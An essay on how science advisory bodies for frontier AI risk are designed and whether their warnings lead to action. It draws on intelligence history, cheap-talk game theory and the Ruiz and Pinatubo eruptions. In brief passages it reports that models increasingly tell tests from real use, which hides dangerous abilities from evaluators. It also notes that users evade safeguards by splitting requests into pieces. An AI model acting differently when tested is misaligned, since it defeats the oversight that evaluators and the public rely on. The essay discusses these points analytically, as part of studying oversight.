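# Science Advisory Bodies for Frontier AI Risk: Their Design and Whether Their Warnings Are Acted On

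## What a science advisory body does and how a warning becomes action

A science advisory body is a group of experts appointed by a government, an international organisation or a company to inform decisions that others have the authority to make. *Principles and Structures of Science Advice* (Gluckman, Quirion and colleagues, 2022) traces the formal practice to the years after the Second World War, when it mostly served defence. In the past few years, the United Nations, the European Union, national governments and AI companies have set up expert bodies and posts of this kind for artificial intelligence, mainly to warn of risks from the most capable systems. People still disagree about how to design such a body and whether placing experts among the decision-makers makes action on a warning more likely.

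Gluckman and colleagues divide science advice into evidence synthesis and brokerage. Evidence synthesis establishes what researchers know about a question and how certain they are. In brokerage, advisers hold a continuing conversation with officials to help them frame the problem and understand what the evidence implies, without telling them what to choose. An advisory body may do this work on request, in a crisis, or to support international negotiations. It may also look ahead for problems, which is how most warnings arise.

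The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists a clear distinction between advising and deciding first among its principles for science advice. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the same distinction in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which outlined possible global bodies for AI. A commission would build expert consensus on risks, and a separate organisation would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance.

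### Frontier AI, its risks and who can act on them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing images, unlike one that only plays Go. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, helped bring the term into official use. Some definitions are broader. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes leading specialised models, robots, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It sets no threshold of computing power, because the frontier moves. In 2023 the UK paper could still describe agents as prone to getting stuck in loops, so the technology an advisory body assesses changes between its reports.

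*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use (fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and, at the extreme, systems that escape human control) and systemic effects on jobs and human autonomy. The evidence for these risks is very uneven. Criminals and state-associated attackers already use AI in their operations, so a warning about cyberattacks can be based on observed events. A warning about loss of control over some future system rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Qualified experts disagree about that forecast, and no past event can settle the matter. Policymakers therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench useless rules and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

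Several parties can act, each on a different part of the problem. Companies decide what to train, when to release it and with which safeguards. Twelve of them published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, though most such measures remained voluntary. National governments can legislate and can protect hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. The EU can bind companies that sell in its market, and its AI Act lets a scientific panel formally alert the regulator. The UN has its own scientific panel on AI but no direct authority over AI developers. Ho and colleagues point out that national rules may fail even at home, because people can use or misuse a model from across a border. A warning about an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, loses much of its value on the day of release because nobody can recall the model after that.

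### Signs, warnings and uptake

A warning is a statement that a specified harm may occur unless someone acts. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016), a study of alerts about war and mass atrocities, argues for separating warnings from signs and indications. A worrying test score in the appendix of a technical report is a sign, and it becomes a warning when someone describes the possible harm to a person who could act. *Worse, Not Better?* (Brante, de Franco and colleagues, 2011), a study of conflict prevention in the EU, notes that inquiries into failures look for signs but often neglect to check whether anyone turned them into a message, or whether the message arrived.

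Uptake is what decision-makers do with advice: reject it, accept it on paper, or carry it out. Experts don't always aim to have their advice carried out. Meyer (2020) observed in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* that many are satisfied to be "heard and understood" and do not press for their advice to be accepted or prioritized.

### Five steps from knowledge to action

Brante and colleagues divide the path between knowledge and prevention into four tasks: forecasting, warning, prioritising and considering action. It helps to split "warning" in two, because a message can land on the right desk and meet disbelief there. It also helps to follow "considering action" through to the deed, because a decision by itself protects nobody. That gives five steps:

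1. Someone notices the danger.
2. The warning reaches a person with the authority to act.
3. That person believes it.
4. That person gives it priority over other business.
5. Somebody carries out the action.

An invented case shows how much can go wrong. A national advisory panel on AI reports to a technology minister. A company plans to release a new model in eight weeks, and a panel member who has tested an early version finds that it can break into control software used by many water utilities. The panel estimates a one-in-ten chance that, if nothing changes, somebody will use the model to cut off a town's water within a year. It wants the company to block requests for such break-ins before release and the utilities to repair the software.

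The danger might have gone unnoticed if the company had given the panel no early access, or if the testers had concentrated on biological weapons that month and nobody had tried water systems. Tests may also fail to reveal a dangerous ability because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A deeper difficulty is that nobody has had the chance to test theories about a novel risk, as Brante and colleagues concede. Forecasters of war can learn from the four or five new armed conflicts that break out each year, and this difference limits how far research on war applies to AI.

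Even if the tester finds the flaw, the finding may appear only in a technical annex. The panel's terms may also limit it to the questions the minister asked, which did not cover water. Or the warning may go only to the technology minister, who cannot order the utilities to do anything and may have no legal power to delay the release, so the government can be warned without the warning reaching anyone able to act on it.

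Suppose the warning reaches the technology minister, the water minister and the company's chief executive. None of them can check the test personally, so they judge the people who sent the warning. Meyer writes that officials hear competing warnings, many of them tied to requests for money, and learn to look for the interest behind a claim. They may not act if the company's own scientists call the test unrealistic, or if last year's warning from the same panel came to nothing. The break-in is also easier to believe than the "one in ten" estimate, because another laboratory can repeat it, while nobody can repeat the coming year to check the odds.

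A minister may believe a warning and still put other problems first. The water minister is already dealing with a drought, and must weigh a possible attack next year against taps that are dry this week. Brante and colleagues compare this to attending to the crocodile near the canoe and missing the waterfall down the river. Monnier, Benett and colleagues, in *Warning Without Response*, likewise find that existing crises reduce both the willingness and the capacity to deal with what still looks abstract. Yet setting a warning aside at this stage isn't always a failure. An institution that acted on every warning would paralyse itself, and a minister may reasonably conclude that the same staff and money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

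Suppose now that the ministers and the company both agree. The company blocks the obvious requests, but users get round the block by splitting a request into smaller pieces, a weakness that Bengio and colleagues document in real safeguards. Half the utilities have no engineer free to repair the software. After three months the ministers have turned to other matters, and nobody asks how many repairs remain. EUISS (2024), the EU's institute for security studies, found this kind of gap in the EU's conflict warning system. It praised the forecasting but found no adequate mechanism to sustain preventive action afterwards.

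In practice the steps blur. In the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Max Bazerman, who studies "predictable surprises", asked whether a leader who missed a danger had failed to notice it or had noticed and failed to act, and thought the answer often lay in between. The sequence is still useful for seeing what a reform can achieve. If each step succeeds four times in five, given that the one before it succeeded, the chance of getting through all five is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. Making one step certain raises that only to 41%. (The figures are illustrative; nobody has measured the real ones for AI.)

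A reform may also help at one step and hurt at another. Suppose a closer relationship with the minister raises the chance that a warning arrives from 80% to 95%, but makes the panel so attentive to the minister's agenda that its chance of noticing an unwelcome danger falls from 80% to 60%. The overall chance then drops to 29%. According to Brante and colleagues, analysts inside bureaucracies consider what a warning will mean for policy and for their own careers, which is some reason to take this possibility seriously.

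### What designers can vary

Six features come up repeatedly in arguments about how to design an advisory body. The table lists the steps where each feature would be expected to help.

| Feature | What the designer decides | Where it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of members | Who chooses the experts, and whether they serve as individuals or as representatives | Belief |
| Own-initiative power | Whether the body may raise a matter nobody has asked it about | Reaching someone with authority |
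| Access to non-public information | Whether members can see unreleased models, internal tests or intelligence | Noticing |
| Publication right | Whether the experts may publish without the consent of the organisation they advise or examine | Reaching others who can act |
| Duty to respond | Whether the recipient must answer, usually in public and by a deadline | Priority |
| Closeness to the decision-maker | How directly and how often the experts meet the person who decides | Reaching that person, and belief |

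None of the six directly affects the last step. Even a duty to respond only requires a minister to answer, and a minister can do that by accepting the recommendation without acting on it.

The features can also conflict with each other. Gluckman and colleagues want advisers to be independent, with the freedom to take up issues on their own initiative, and to have assured access to decision-makers. They favour openness by default but accept that security may limit it. A company that shows outsiders an unreleased model may demand silence in return, so a body may have to give up its right to publish to gain access.

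Existing bodies combine the features differently. Canada and New Zealand have had individual chief science advisers. The prime minister chairs Japan's council for science and technology, whose members include experts and cabinet ministers. The European Commission had a single chief adviser for one presidential term, then replaced the post with a group of seven after concerns that one person held too much influence.

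### Three forms of embedding

Embedding means placing experts inside the organisation that makes the decisions. The word covers three different arrangements, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

An adviser in the leader's office can talk to the leader informally but has no power to decide. Gluckman and colleagues think informal exchange is often the most influential kind of advice, and it usually depends on a shared workplace or regular meetings. In the invented case, such an adviser could tell the prime minister about the water systems the same afternoon. REF's *Improving early warning for preventive action by the European Union*, which summarizes the findings of Brante's team for Britain's assessment of university research, lists relationships between those who warn and those who receive warnings among the main reasons why officials notice them. That supports closeness in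 general, but the finding concerns foreign policy and doesn't isolate the effect of working in the leader's office.

An expert with a vote or veto shares authority over the decision and so is no longer purely an adviser. If the company needed a safety specialist's consent before release, the specialist could hold back the model until the safeguard worked, even if the chief executive remained unconvinced. But a veto over the release would not repair software at the utilities.

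AI companies have begun to discuss embedded evaluators, who work for someone else but see what the company's employees see. Such an evaluator might have found the flaw months earlier, while the company was still training the model. But if the terms of access let the evaluator report only to the company, and the company did nothing, the evaluator could not alert the utilities.

### Accepted advice and reduced risk

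A government can count the recommendations it has accepted, but it is much harder to establish that a risk has fallen, and either can happen without the other. The ministers may accept all the panel's advice on the water systems, but the repairs may never happen. Or they may reject the advice, and the company may fix the problem anyway because it fears a lawsuit. Counting acceptances would make the first case a success and the second a failure.

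The OECD's *Scientific Advice for Policy Making* observes that advisory bodies "usually consider that their role ends when the advice is provided", as Piotrowski reported for the news site SciDev.Net. The paper says they should also monitor the effects of their advice.

One year without an attack is little evidence that the repairs worked or that the warning was a false alarm. If the panel's estimate was right, there is a 90% chance of no attack in a year even if nobody acts, and a 95% chance if the repairs halve the risk. For rare harms, an evaluator therefore has to look at the things that should lower the risk, such as how many utilities have repaired their software and whether the break-in used in the original test still works.

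## Theories of how close an adviser should be to the decision-maker

An adviser who sees the minister every day learns what the minister is about to decide and can speak up in time, but may also come to share the minister's hopes or learn which findings are unwelcome. Scholars of intelligence, science policy and economics have tried to say how these effects balance. An early and still influential argument about this took place among American intelligence analysts.

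### Kent and Kendall

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, helped run the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA. After the war the State Department took over the branch and distributed its staff among the regional bureaus that made policy. Kent resigned, and in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949) he argued for keeping analysts in a separate organisation.

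According to *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* (Davis, 1992), Kent wanted some distance between analysts and policymakers because he thought there was no cure for analysts bending their conclusions towards the wishes and fears of the person they worked for. Good administration could stop a policy official from filling an analyst's days with trivial questions, but it couldn't prevent this bias. Kent still wanted constant contact, because analysts who don't know what officials are deciding produce work that nobody uses, and he conceded that too much distance was the greater danger. Intelligence needed guidance from policymakers, he wrote, but "must not be so close that it loses its objectivity and integrity of judgement".

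Willmoore Kendall, a political philosopher who had briefly run a branch of intelligence analysts, reviewed the book that year and thought Kent had misunderstood the analyst's job. He complained that Kent's analysts treated the future as a tape already printed inside a machine, which they only had to read out. Kendall wanted them to tell elected leaders which parts of the future those leaders could change. He saw little use in a forecast that General de Gaulle would take power within six months. A good forecast would name the factors that would determine whether de Gaulle took power and explain how outsiders could affect them. Analysts can't write that kind of forecast without knowing what the government is able and willing to do, so Kendall's approach required them to work close to politics. In the invented case of the water utilities, Kendall would have wanted the panel to say how much each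 safeguard and repair would lower the one-in-ten chance of an attack.

Kent never answered the review, and Davis doubts that the two men had much of a debate, but the CIA did move between their positions. In the 1960s and 1970s, most of its analysts feared that contact with policymakers would corrupt them. In the 1980s, Robert Gates, who ran the agency's analysis, wanted them "down in the trenches with the policymakers", and analysts gave more informal briefings and wrote more memos on request. Davis, who had served under Kent, welcomed much of the change, but he did not count the warnings that policymakers heeded before and after it. The argument was still open in 2020, when *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* (Brown, 2020) took it up again.

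Kent himself came to think that the right distance between analysts and officials depended on the task. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003) reconstructs this view from notes for lectures he gave in the early 1970s. Kent believed that warnings failed because the two groups were too far apart. In his view, analysts warned too often because they dreaded missing something. Officials knew this, and also knew that even a minor crisis abroad might set a hundred people to work on contingency plans. His main remedy was "more talk between the two".

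Judgements about what an adversary intended failed for the opposite reason. Analysts and officials already agreed, so neither had much cause to reopen the question. In September 1962 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed and was right, but he had only intuition to support his view. He was away when the estimate came out, and Kent thought he would have failed even if the president had heard him out, because the leading experts on the Soviet Union all disagreed with him. Kent's own office had drafted the estimate, so he had a reason to believe that nobody could have overturned it. Still, McCone had the rank and access that embedding offers, and Kent may well have been right that they could not replace evidence. Someone who warns of a harm on which experts disagree is in a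 similar position.

### Where advice ends and policy begins

Kent assumed that analysts could establish the facts and leave the choices to others. Sheila Jasanoff challenged that division in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the scientific committees that advised American regulators on chemicals, drugs and air pollution. Regulators often have to act on evidence that would not settle the question for researchers, such as tumours in rats when the question is whether a chemical endangers people. A scientist who says how much evidence is enough has already made part of the policy. Jasanoff found that advisers and agencies negotiated over which questions to call scientific, and that advice held up better politically when they had room to do so. If she is right, keeping advisers at a distance from decision-makers can't keep policy judgements out of their advice. The panel in the water case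 would make such a judgement when it decided which test score to call dangerous.

Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) describes four roles an adviser can choose. A "pure scientist" publishes findings without regard to their use, and a "science arbiter" answers officials' factual questions. An "issue advocate" argues for one course of action, while an "honest broker" lays out a range of options and the consequences of each. Pielke thinks the choice should depend on how uncertain the facts are and how much people agree on the goal. When a tornado is approaching, for example, everyone in the building wants to survive, so knowing its path more or less settles what to do.

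A warning about break-ins at water utilities resembles Pielke's tornado example, because nobody wants the water supply cut off and another laboratory can repeat the test. A warning that future systems may escape human control, and that companies should therefore stop training them, resembles it much less, because experts dispute the danger and people disagree about what they would give up to avoid it. Pielke worries particularly about advisers who push a policy while claiming only to report the science. Any body that can issue warnings on its own initiative will face that accusation, since a warning implies that somebody ought to act.

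David Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, proposed that advice influences decisions when the people involved find it credible (technically sound), salient (relevant to the decision) and legitimate (fair to those with other interests and values). Improving one of these qualities can damage another. If an AI company's engineers help to write an assessment of its model, it will probably be more relevant to the company's decisions, but outsiders may trust it less. Cash and colleagues therefore favoured organisations that work across the boundary between experts and decision-makers and answer to both sides.

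*Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010) treats warning as an attempt at persuasion, whose effect depends on who speaks, to whom and how, as well as on the evidence. Two of the same researchers, de Franco and Meyer (2011), illustrate the problem in their *Introduction* to a book on transnational risks with a scene from the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which a climate scientist gives a room of diplomats a forceful but vague warning and fails to convince them. Closeness should make a warning more persuasive, because familiarity can build trust and a close adviser knows which details the official needs.

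### A model of advice from a biased expert

Unlike these accounts, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives a way to calculate how much information is lost when an adviser and a decision-maker want different things, though it relies on strict assumptions. In the model, the severity of a danger, t, lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser knows t and the minister doesn't. The minister chooses a level of action, a, and wants it to equal t, since too little action leaves people exposed and too much wastes money. The minister's loss is (a − t)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The adviser wants slightly more action, t + b, and both know the size of this bias, b. The adviser can say anything without penalty and the minister can't check it, which is why economists call this cheap talk.

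A biased adviser cannot convey the severity simply by stating it. Suppose the bias is 0.05 and the true severity is 0.40. If the minister took reports at face value, the adviser would report 0.45 to get the preferred amount of action. The minister, knowing this, would subtract 0.05. The adviser would then report 0.50, the minister would subtract more, and exact numbers would soon become meaningless.

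An adviser can still report truthfully in broad categories, because exaggerating means moving up a whole category, which would usually lead to more action than the adviser wants. At a bias of 0.05, the adviser can use at most three messages. "Low" covers severities up to about 0.13, "medium" covers those from there to 0.47, and "high" covers the rest. The minister responds to each message with the midpoint of its range, which means action of about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. An adviser who sees a severity of 0.10 would like action of 0.15. Saying "low" leads to action 0.08 below that and saying "medium" leads to action 0.15 above it, so the adviser tells the truth.

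Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, locates the cuts by requiring that an adviser exactly on the border between two categories be indifferent between the two messages. The action this adviser wants, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints of the two categories, which requires each category to be wider than the one below it by 4b. Here 4b is 0.20, and the widths are 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. With N categories, the lowest of width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1. It is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can use at most three.

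The minister is therefore least able to distinguish between the most serious dangers. The adviser describes severities of 0.5 and 1.0 alike as "high", and the minister responds to both with an action of 0.73, which is too much for the first and far too little for the second. Because the adviser always wants more action, the minister has most reason to discount "high". At a bias of 0.25, even two categories are impossible, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 equals 1 and the lower category would have no width. The minister then does best to choose 0.5 whatever the adviser says.

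Without advice, the minister always chooses 0.5, and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With three possible messages, it falls to about 0.016. If the minister instead handed over the decision, the adviser would always choose 0.05 too much, for a loss of 0.05², or 0.0025, less than a sixth of the loss with advice. The minister would accept a small, predictable error to avoid larger ones. Wouter Dessein analysed this choice in 2002. Foerster and Habermacher summarise his result as showing that a decision-maker often delegates to avoid losing information in communication.

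| Bias (b) | Most messages possible | Expected loss with the best advice | Expected loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In this version of the model, the decision-maker does better by delegating to the adviser whenever advice would convey any information. Delegation stops being better at a bias of about 0.29, where the adviser's overshoot does as much harm as ignorance. This is a poor argument for government by experts, because the model contains a single decision with a single goal, while a minister has to weigh water security against schools and hospitals and answer to voters for the result.

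The number of messages in the table is also only a maximum. Sobel points out that in every such game the two sides can get stuck in an equilibrium where the minister ignores the adviser, and the adviser, expecting this, has no reason to say anything useful. This can happen even if they want exactly the same thing, so it could happen to a new advisory panel with no conflict of interest.

Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof and confirmed the theorem. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that messages became less informative as the players' preferences diverged, as the model predicts, but the equilibrium that was best for both players did not fully explain their behaviour.

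### What each form of embedding changes

An adviser who moves into the minister's office may come to want more of what the minister wants. Suppose daily contact shrinks the bias, the gap between what the two want, from 0.05 to 0.01. The adviser can then use seven different messages instead of three, and the minister's expected loss falls from 0.016 to 0.003. This is the strongest theoretical case for closeness, and it doesn't assume that the adviser is charming or that the minister trusts them.

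It also describes the capture that critics fear, in which an adviser appointed to give candid advice comes to serve the interests of the organisation advised. Capture closes the gap in aims. Suppose the public wants action at t + 0.05, and the adviser begins with the public's aims but adopts the minister's after a year in the office. The adviser then reports the exact severity, and the minister acts on it. Even the public gains, because the better information outweighs the loss of an adviser who shared its aims. Its expected loss falls from about 0.018 to 0.0025.

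That holds only while the captured adviser keeps looking for danger and reports all of it. If capture meant that the adviser learned nothing in about one case in five, and admitted it, the whole gain would disappear. An adviser who wrongly reported that all was well would do more damage. Kent's worry about what analysts would conclude was of this kind, as was the previous section's example of a panel that stops noticing unwelcome dangers. The adviser need not act in bad faith. *How Do I Deal With Politicization?*, a chapter for intelligence analysts, quotes Davis's definition, which counts an assessment as politicised if its author conspicuously disregards sound method, even without a motive. The model also leaves out every listener except the minister. An independent adviser with a right to publish could warn parliament or the utilities, and a captured one probably wouldn't.

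Embedded evaluators can also bring evidence that the decision-maker can check. Sobel explains why this matters. Suppose an adviser wants as much action as possible, can't lie, and can prove how severe a danger is. The adviser will show the proof when severity is at its maximum. The minister can then infer from silence that severity is lower, so an adviser with the next most severe case will also want to show the proof, and so on down the scale. The minister learns the severity in every case, but would have learned nothing from the same adviser's unsupported word. The argument works in reverse for a company that wants as little action as possible. If it could prove that its model was safe and stayed silent, the minister should assume the worst.

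This holds less well for AI. The minister has to know that the proof exists, and an evaluator bound to secrecy can't hand it over. Some proofs also work in only one direction. Sobel's example is a pianist, who can show that she plays at least this well but can't show that she plays no better, since she might be holding back. Similarly, a test can show that an AI model is able to break into a water system, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it can't, particularly if the model can distinguish a test from real use. For a disputed forecast about systems nobody has built, no evaluator can produce the kind of proof Sobel describes.

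An expert with a vote or veto holds some of the power that Dessein's decision-maker gives away, but a veto only allows the expert to refuse. Having a veto makes less difference than one might expect. A release is a yes-or-no choice that depends on a decision threshold, the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth its cost. Let the scale from 0 to 1 stand for that probability. Suppose a company would hold back a model above 50% and its safety specialist would do so above 45%. If the specialist says "hold" whenever the probability exceeds 45%, the company should then expect a probability of about 72% on average. Because this is above its own threshold, the company complies, and a formal veto adds nothing.

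If the company would instead hold back only above 90%, the specialist's advice to hold would no longer persuade it, so a veto would change the outcome. A veto therefore matters most when the company's and the specialist's aims are far apart. That is also when the company has least reason to grant one, so outsiders would probably have to impose it. Whether the public would benefit depends on whose threshold is closer to the public's, which the model doesn't determine.

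As a compromise, a company might let an expert design the safeguards while the board keeps the right to reject them. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves a decision-maker worse off than delegating outright, unless the decision-maker and the expert have extremely different aims. The expert starts proposing what the board will accept, so the board loses some of the information it delegated to get.

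### Where the assumptions fail

Crawford and Sobel's model assumes that the minister knows exactly how biased the adviser is and can correct for it, but real ministers usually don't know this. An evaluator who depends on AI companies for work may favour too little action, and a researcher who has spent a career on catastrophic risk may favour too much. A minister who can't tell a careful scientist from a campaigner has to discount what both say, which gives the scientist a reason to avoid alarming words that a campaigner would also use. A close relationship could help here even if nobody's aims changed, because the minister would learn how the adviser tends to err.

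The minister could learn the same thing from a record of past warnings, but advisers know they are being judged on that record. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) models experts who want to look well informed and are judged by comparing their advice with what later happens. At best, such experts can credibly say which of two ways the evidence points but not how strongly, even though they have no stake in the policy. A panel in that position could tell a minister that a model was more dangerous than expected, but putting the risk at "one in ten" would add no further information.

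An attacker can also distort an adviser's track record. Kolb and Conitzer (2020), in *Crying about a strategic wolf*, studied repeated warnings about an adversary who can delay an attack so that the expert seems to have raised a false alarm. The delays increase "warning fatigue", but they also make the expert less tempted to exaggerate, because false alarms do the expert more harm. This seems relevant to cyberattacks with AI, where the attacker may read the warning. When a forecast of loss of control is disputed, years may pass without evidence that confirms or refutes it, so the adviser builds no useful track record.

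The assumption that the adviser knows the truth is harder to defend for such a forecast. If a minister and an adviser disagree because they hold different beliefs about the future, aligning their aims won't settle it. Delegation also becomes riskier, because the figure of 0.0025 assumes that the adviser sees the severity perfectly. An adviser whose estimates were typically off by 0.3, and who acted on them with full confidence, would produce a loss of about 0.09, worse than having no adviser. The case for giving experts power over a decision is therefore much stronger when they can measure the danger than when they have to predict it.

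Crawford and Sobel's model has one adviser, but most advisory bodies have many members, and competition between them can greatly improve the advice. Sobel describes a game in which two advisers both know the truth and report separately. If their reports match, the minister acts on them, and if they differ, the minister does something that neither adviser would like. When the advisers' biases are small enough, both do best by being honest. But this works only if honest advisers would agree, and experts on the future of AI sincerely disagree, so a minister who punished every disagreement would teach them to hide it.

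The quality of advice also depends on whether experts talk to each other before giving it. Catonini (2023) compared advice given with and without such discussion, for experts who care about their reputations and are therefore tempted to repeat what everyone already believes. Conferring first makes their advice more informative when there is little prior uncertainty and less informative when there is a lot. Conferring also becomes more attractive as the number of experts grows. For a small panel on a wide-open question, such as whether future AI systems will escape control, this favours collecting each member's estimate before the first meeting.

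## Disasters in which warnings were ignored, heeded or false

Inquiries into disasters often establish hour by hour who knew about a danger and whom they told, so they can show where a warning stopped being passed on. Two volcanic eruptions make a good first comparison because scientists in both countries had mapped the danger beforehand and sat on an official emergency committee. A fairly small eruption at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia killed more than 20,000 people in November 1985, while the world's largest eruption in over half a century, at Pinatubo in the Philippines, killed between 200 and 300 in June 1991.

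### Nevado del Ruiz

Climbers on Ruiz began reporting earthquakes and gas plumes in December 1984. A United Nations scientist inspected the volcano in March 1985 and recommended seismographs, a map of the areas at risk and an emergency plan. According to the National Academies' *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, a chapter of an American study team's report, the new seismographs recorded between 5 and 20 earthquakes a day in August. INGEOMINAS, Colombia's geological institute, pointed out that such earthquakes had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time worldwide.

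Officials were slow to believe that the volcano Nevado del Ruiz was dangerous. A mudflow in 1845 had killed 1,000 people and crossed the site where the town of Armero later stood, but nobody alive remembered it. A 1985 civil defence booklet covered about a dozen hazards but not volcanoes. *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (Voight, 1990) describes a long period of institutional scepticism, which ended on 11 September when the volcano threw out steam, ash and rock.

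INGEOMINAS completed a preliminary map on 7 October. Its geologists worried most about lahars, fast flows of mud and debris that can form when an eruption melts a volcano's ice cap. They put the chance of catastrophic lahars at 100% if Ruiz erupted, and their map showed mud covering all of Armero, but they could not say when the volcano would erupt. Civil defence bought radios, gas masks and body bags, and counted the people living along the rivers. The Colombian Congress complained that the two agencies might scare the public. The National Academies team found no evidence that the agencies had done so, though it heard that members of Congress and local officials had feared a panic.

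By October, the warning had reached people with authority, and many of them believed it. Voight calls the catastrophe a "calculated risk". He argues that the government was unwilling to accept the economic and political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm, and that the scientists could not give a date precise enough to make the decision easy.

A rough calculation shows why officials might have preferred to wait. Suppose they had read the 25% figure as the chance of an eruption within six months (an assumption, since INGEOMINAS gave no time limit) and expected 22,000 deaths if it struck before Armero was evacuated. Emptying the town for all six months would have saved 5,500 lives on average, but there was a 75% chance that residents would have spent half a year away from home without an eruption. On any single night, the chance of an eruption was about 1 in 720. That is about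 30 expected deaths a night, but nobody would have noticed this risk on nights without an eruption. By waiting, officials were relying on being able to empty the town within an hour or two of an eruption, which would have avoided both the long evacuation and the deaths.

The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991), another chapter of the same report, reconstructs how they lost it. At about three in the afternoon on 13 November, a steam explosion sent up a column of ash, which later fell on Armero. At five, the regional emergency committee held a scheduled meeting, where the INGEOMINAS representative briefed members from the hazard map and they named Armero among the towns that should prepare to evacuate. By some accounts, the Red Cross ordered the evacuation by radio at about half past seven. But people in Armero had reportedly heard on the radio and from a priest at evening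 mass that they should stay calm, and a storm was interrupting the power.

The main eruption began just after nine. The regional head of civil defence tried to order an evacuation at about a quarter to ten but could not reach Armero by radio, although other people got through later. The mud arrived after eleven. Local officials may have had up to an hour and three-quarters to sound an alarm, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. Officials from the area later said that the mayor had expected a slow flow that would leave plenty of time. In some accounts he was on his amateur radio, saying he saw little danger, when the mud swept him away. The team could not confirm every alert, and many people who might have explained the delay were dead.

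INGEOMINAS had the kind of access that supporters of embedding ask for, at least at regional level, and the committee took its advice within hours. The warning failed between the committee and the town. The committee had planned to use its next meeting, on 15 November, to discuss how local officials would pass a warning to the public. The summary of the National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991) gives estimates of 20,000 to 24,000 deaths at Armero and concludes that city officials never recognised the risk.

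### Pinatubo

In August 1990 Sister Emma Fondevilla and a group of Aeta, the indigenous people of Mount Pinatubo, reported rumbling, cracks in the ground and a landslide. A team from PHIVOLCS, the Philippine government's volcanology institute, at first reassured the provincial governor that the activity was not volcanic, and blamed a recent large earthquake and heavy rain. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, gives the account of the scientists who handled the crisis. It does not settle whether that judgement was right.

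Sister Emma returned in April 1991, after explosions had opened new steam vents. PHIVOLCS still could not tell whether rising magma was the cause, but it recommended evacuating the villages within 10 km of the summit, and about 5,000 Aeta moved into camps. This was a much smaller decision than evacuating a city, and PHIVOLCS made it on much weaker evidence.

A team from the US Geological Survey joined PHIVOLCS later that month. The US Air Force, one of the organisations they would be warning, offered the two groups space at Clark Air Base, near the volcano, while the Philippines and the United States were negotiating over the future of the American bases. The scientists worried that accepting would compromise their neutrality, but they accepted because they needed the housing, communications and helicopters, and because the American team was almost out of money. To limit the damage, they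 made a rule that all information would go first to the Philippine Office of Civil Defense and then to everyone else, including the Air Force. Some people still suspected them of helping the American side, but Punongbayan and colleagues thought that communication with local authorities had not suffered much.

The arrangement proved useful on 13 May, when the scientists, unable to find a suitable aeroplane, measured the volcano's gas from an Air Force helicopter. They estimated that it was releasing 500 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a day. Earthquakes along a fault would not produce gas like that, so magma was probably involved. Over the next two weeks emissions rose tenfold. A colleague abroad, who had seen only some early earthquake records, advised by fax that the swarm was "not very dangerous". The team could disregard this advice because it had the gas data. It thought that without the data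 the advice could have been disastrous, because people in the Philippines tended to defer to foreign experts.

Also on 13 May, the scientists introduced a scale of five alert levels. They knew too little about Pinatubo to promise a prediction, so each level described how restless the volcano was and how soon an eruption might follow. Journalists and the public misread "eruption possible within 2 weeks" as a forecast that it would erupt in two weeks. But officials could tie decisions to the numbered levels. In slides on the crisis, Newhall lists evacuation radii alongside the alert levels and the hazard map as tools the team developed to make itself understood.

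PHIVOLCS had joined the national disaster council in 1990, but no equivalent agency sat on the provincial, town and village councils below it, so the scientists went to those councils themselves. They had to deal with three governors, two of whose posts were in dispute, as well as mayors, military commanders and hundreds of village captains. They also showed a video of what eruptions do, which got the attention even of sceptics, according to *FIRE and MUD*, a collection of papers on Pinatubo. Colombia's civil defence had also sent volunteers to alert local officials and had held a conference in Armero, but the volunteers lacked detailed information about the danger from lahars, according to the National Academies team.

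More than 60,000 people left before Pinatubo's worst eruptions, and Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that over 20,000 of them would otherwise have died. Wolfe and Hoblitt, in *Overview of the Eruptions*, also credit the forecasts with the evacuation of Clark Air Base. Both accounts come from people who took part, who may give their own warnings more credit than an outsider would. But the warnings did not reach everyone. Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, in *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, found that 71% of the 234 residents they surveyed had received one. The other 29% learned of the danger when they saw the first large explosions on 12 June.

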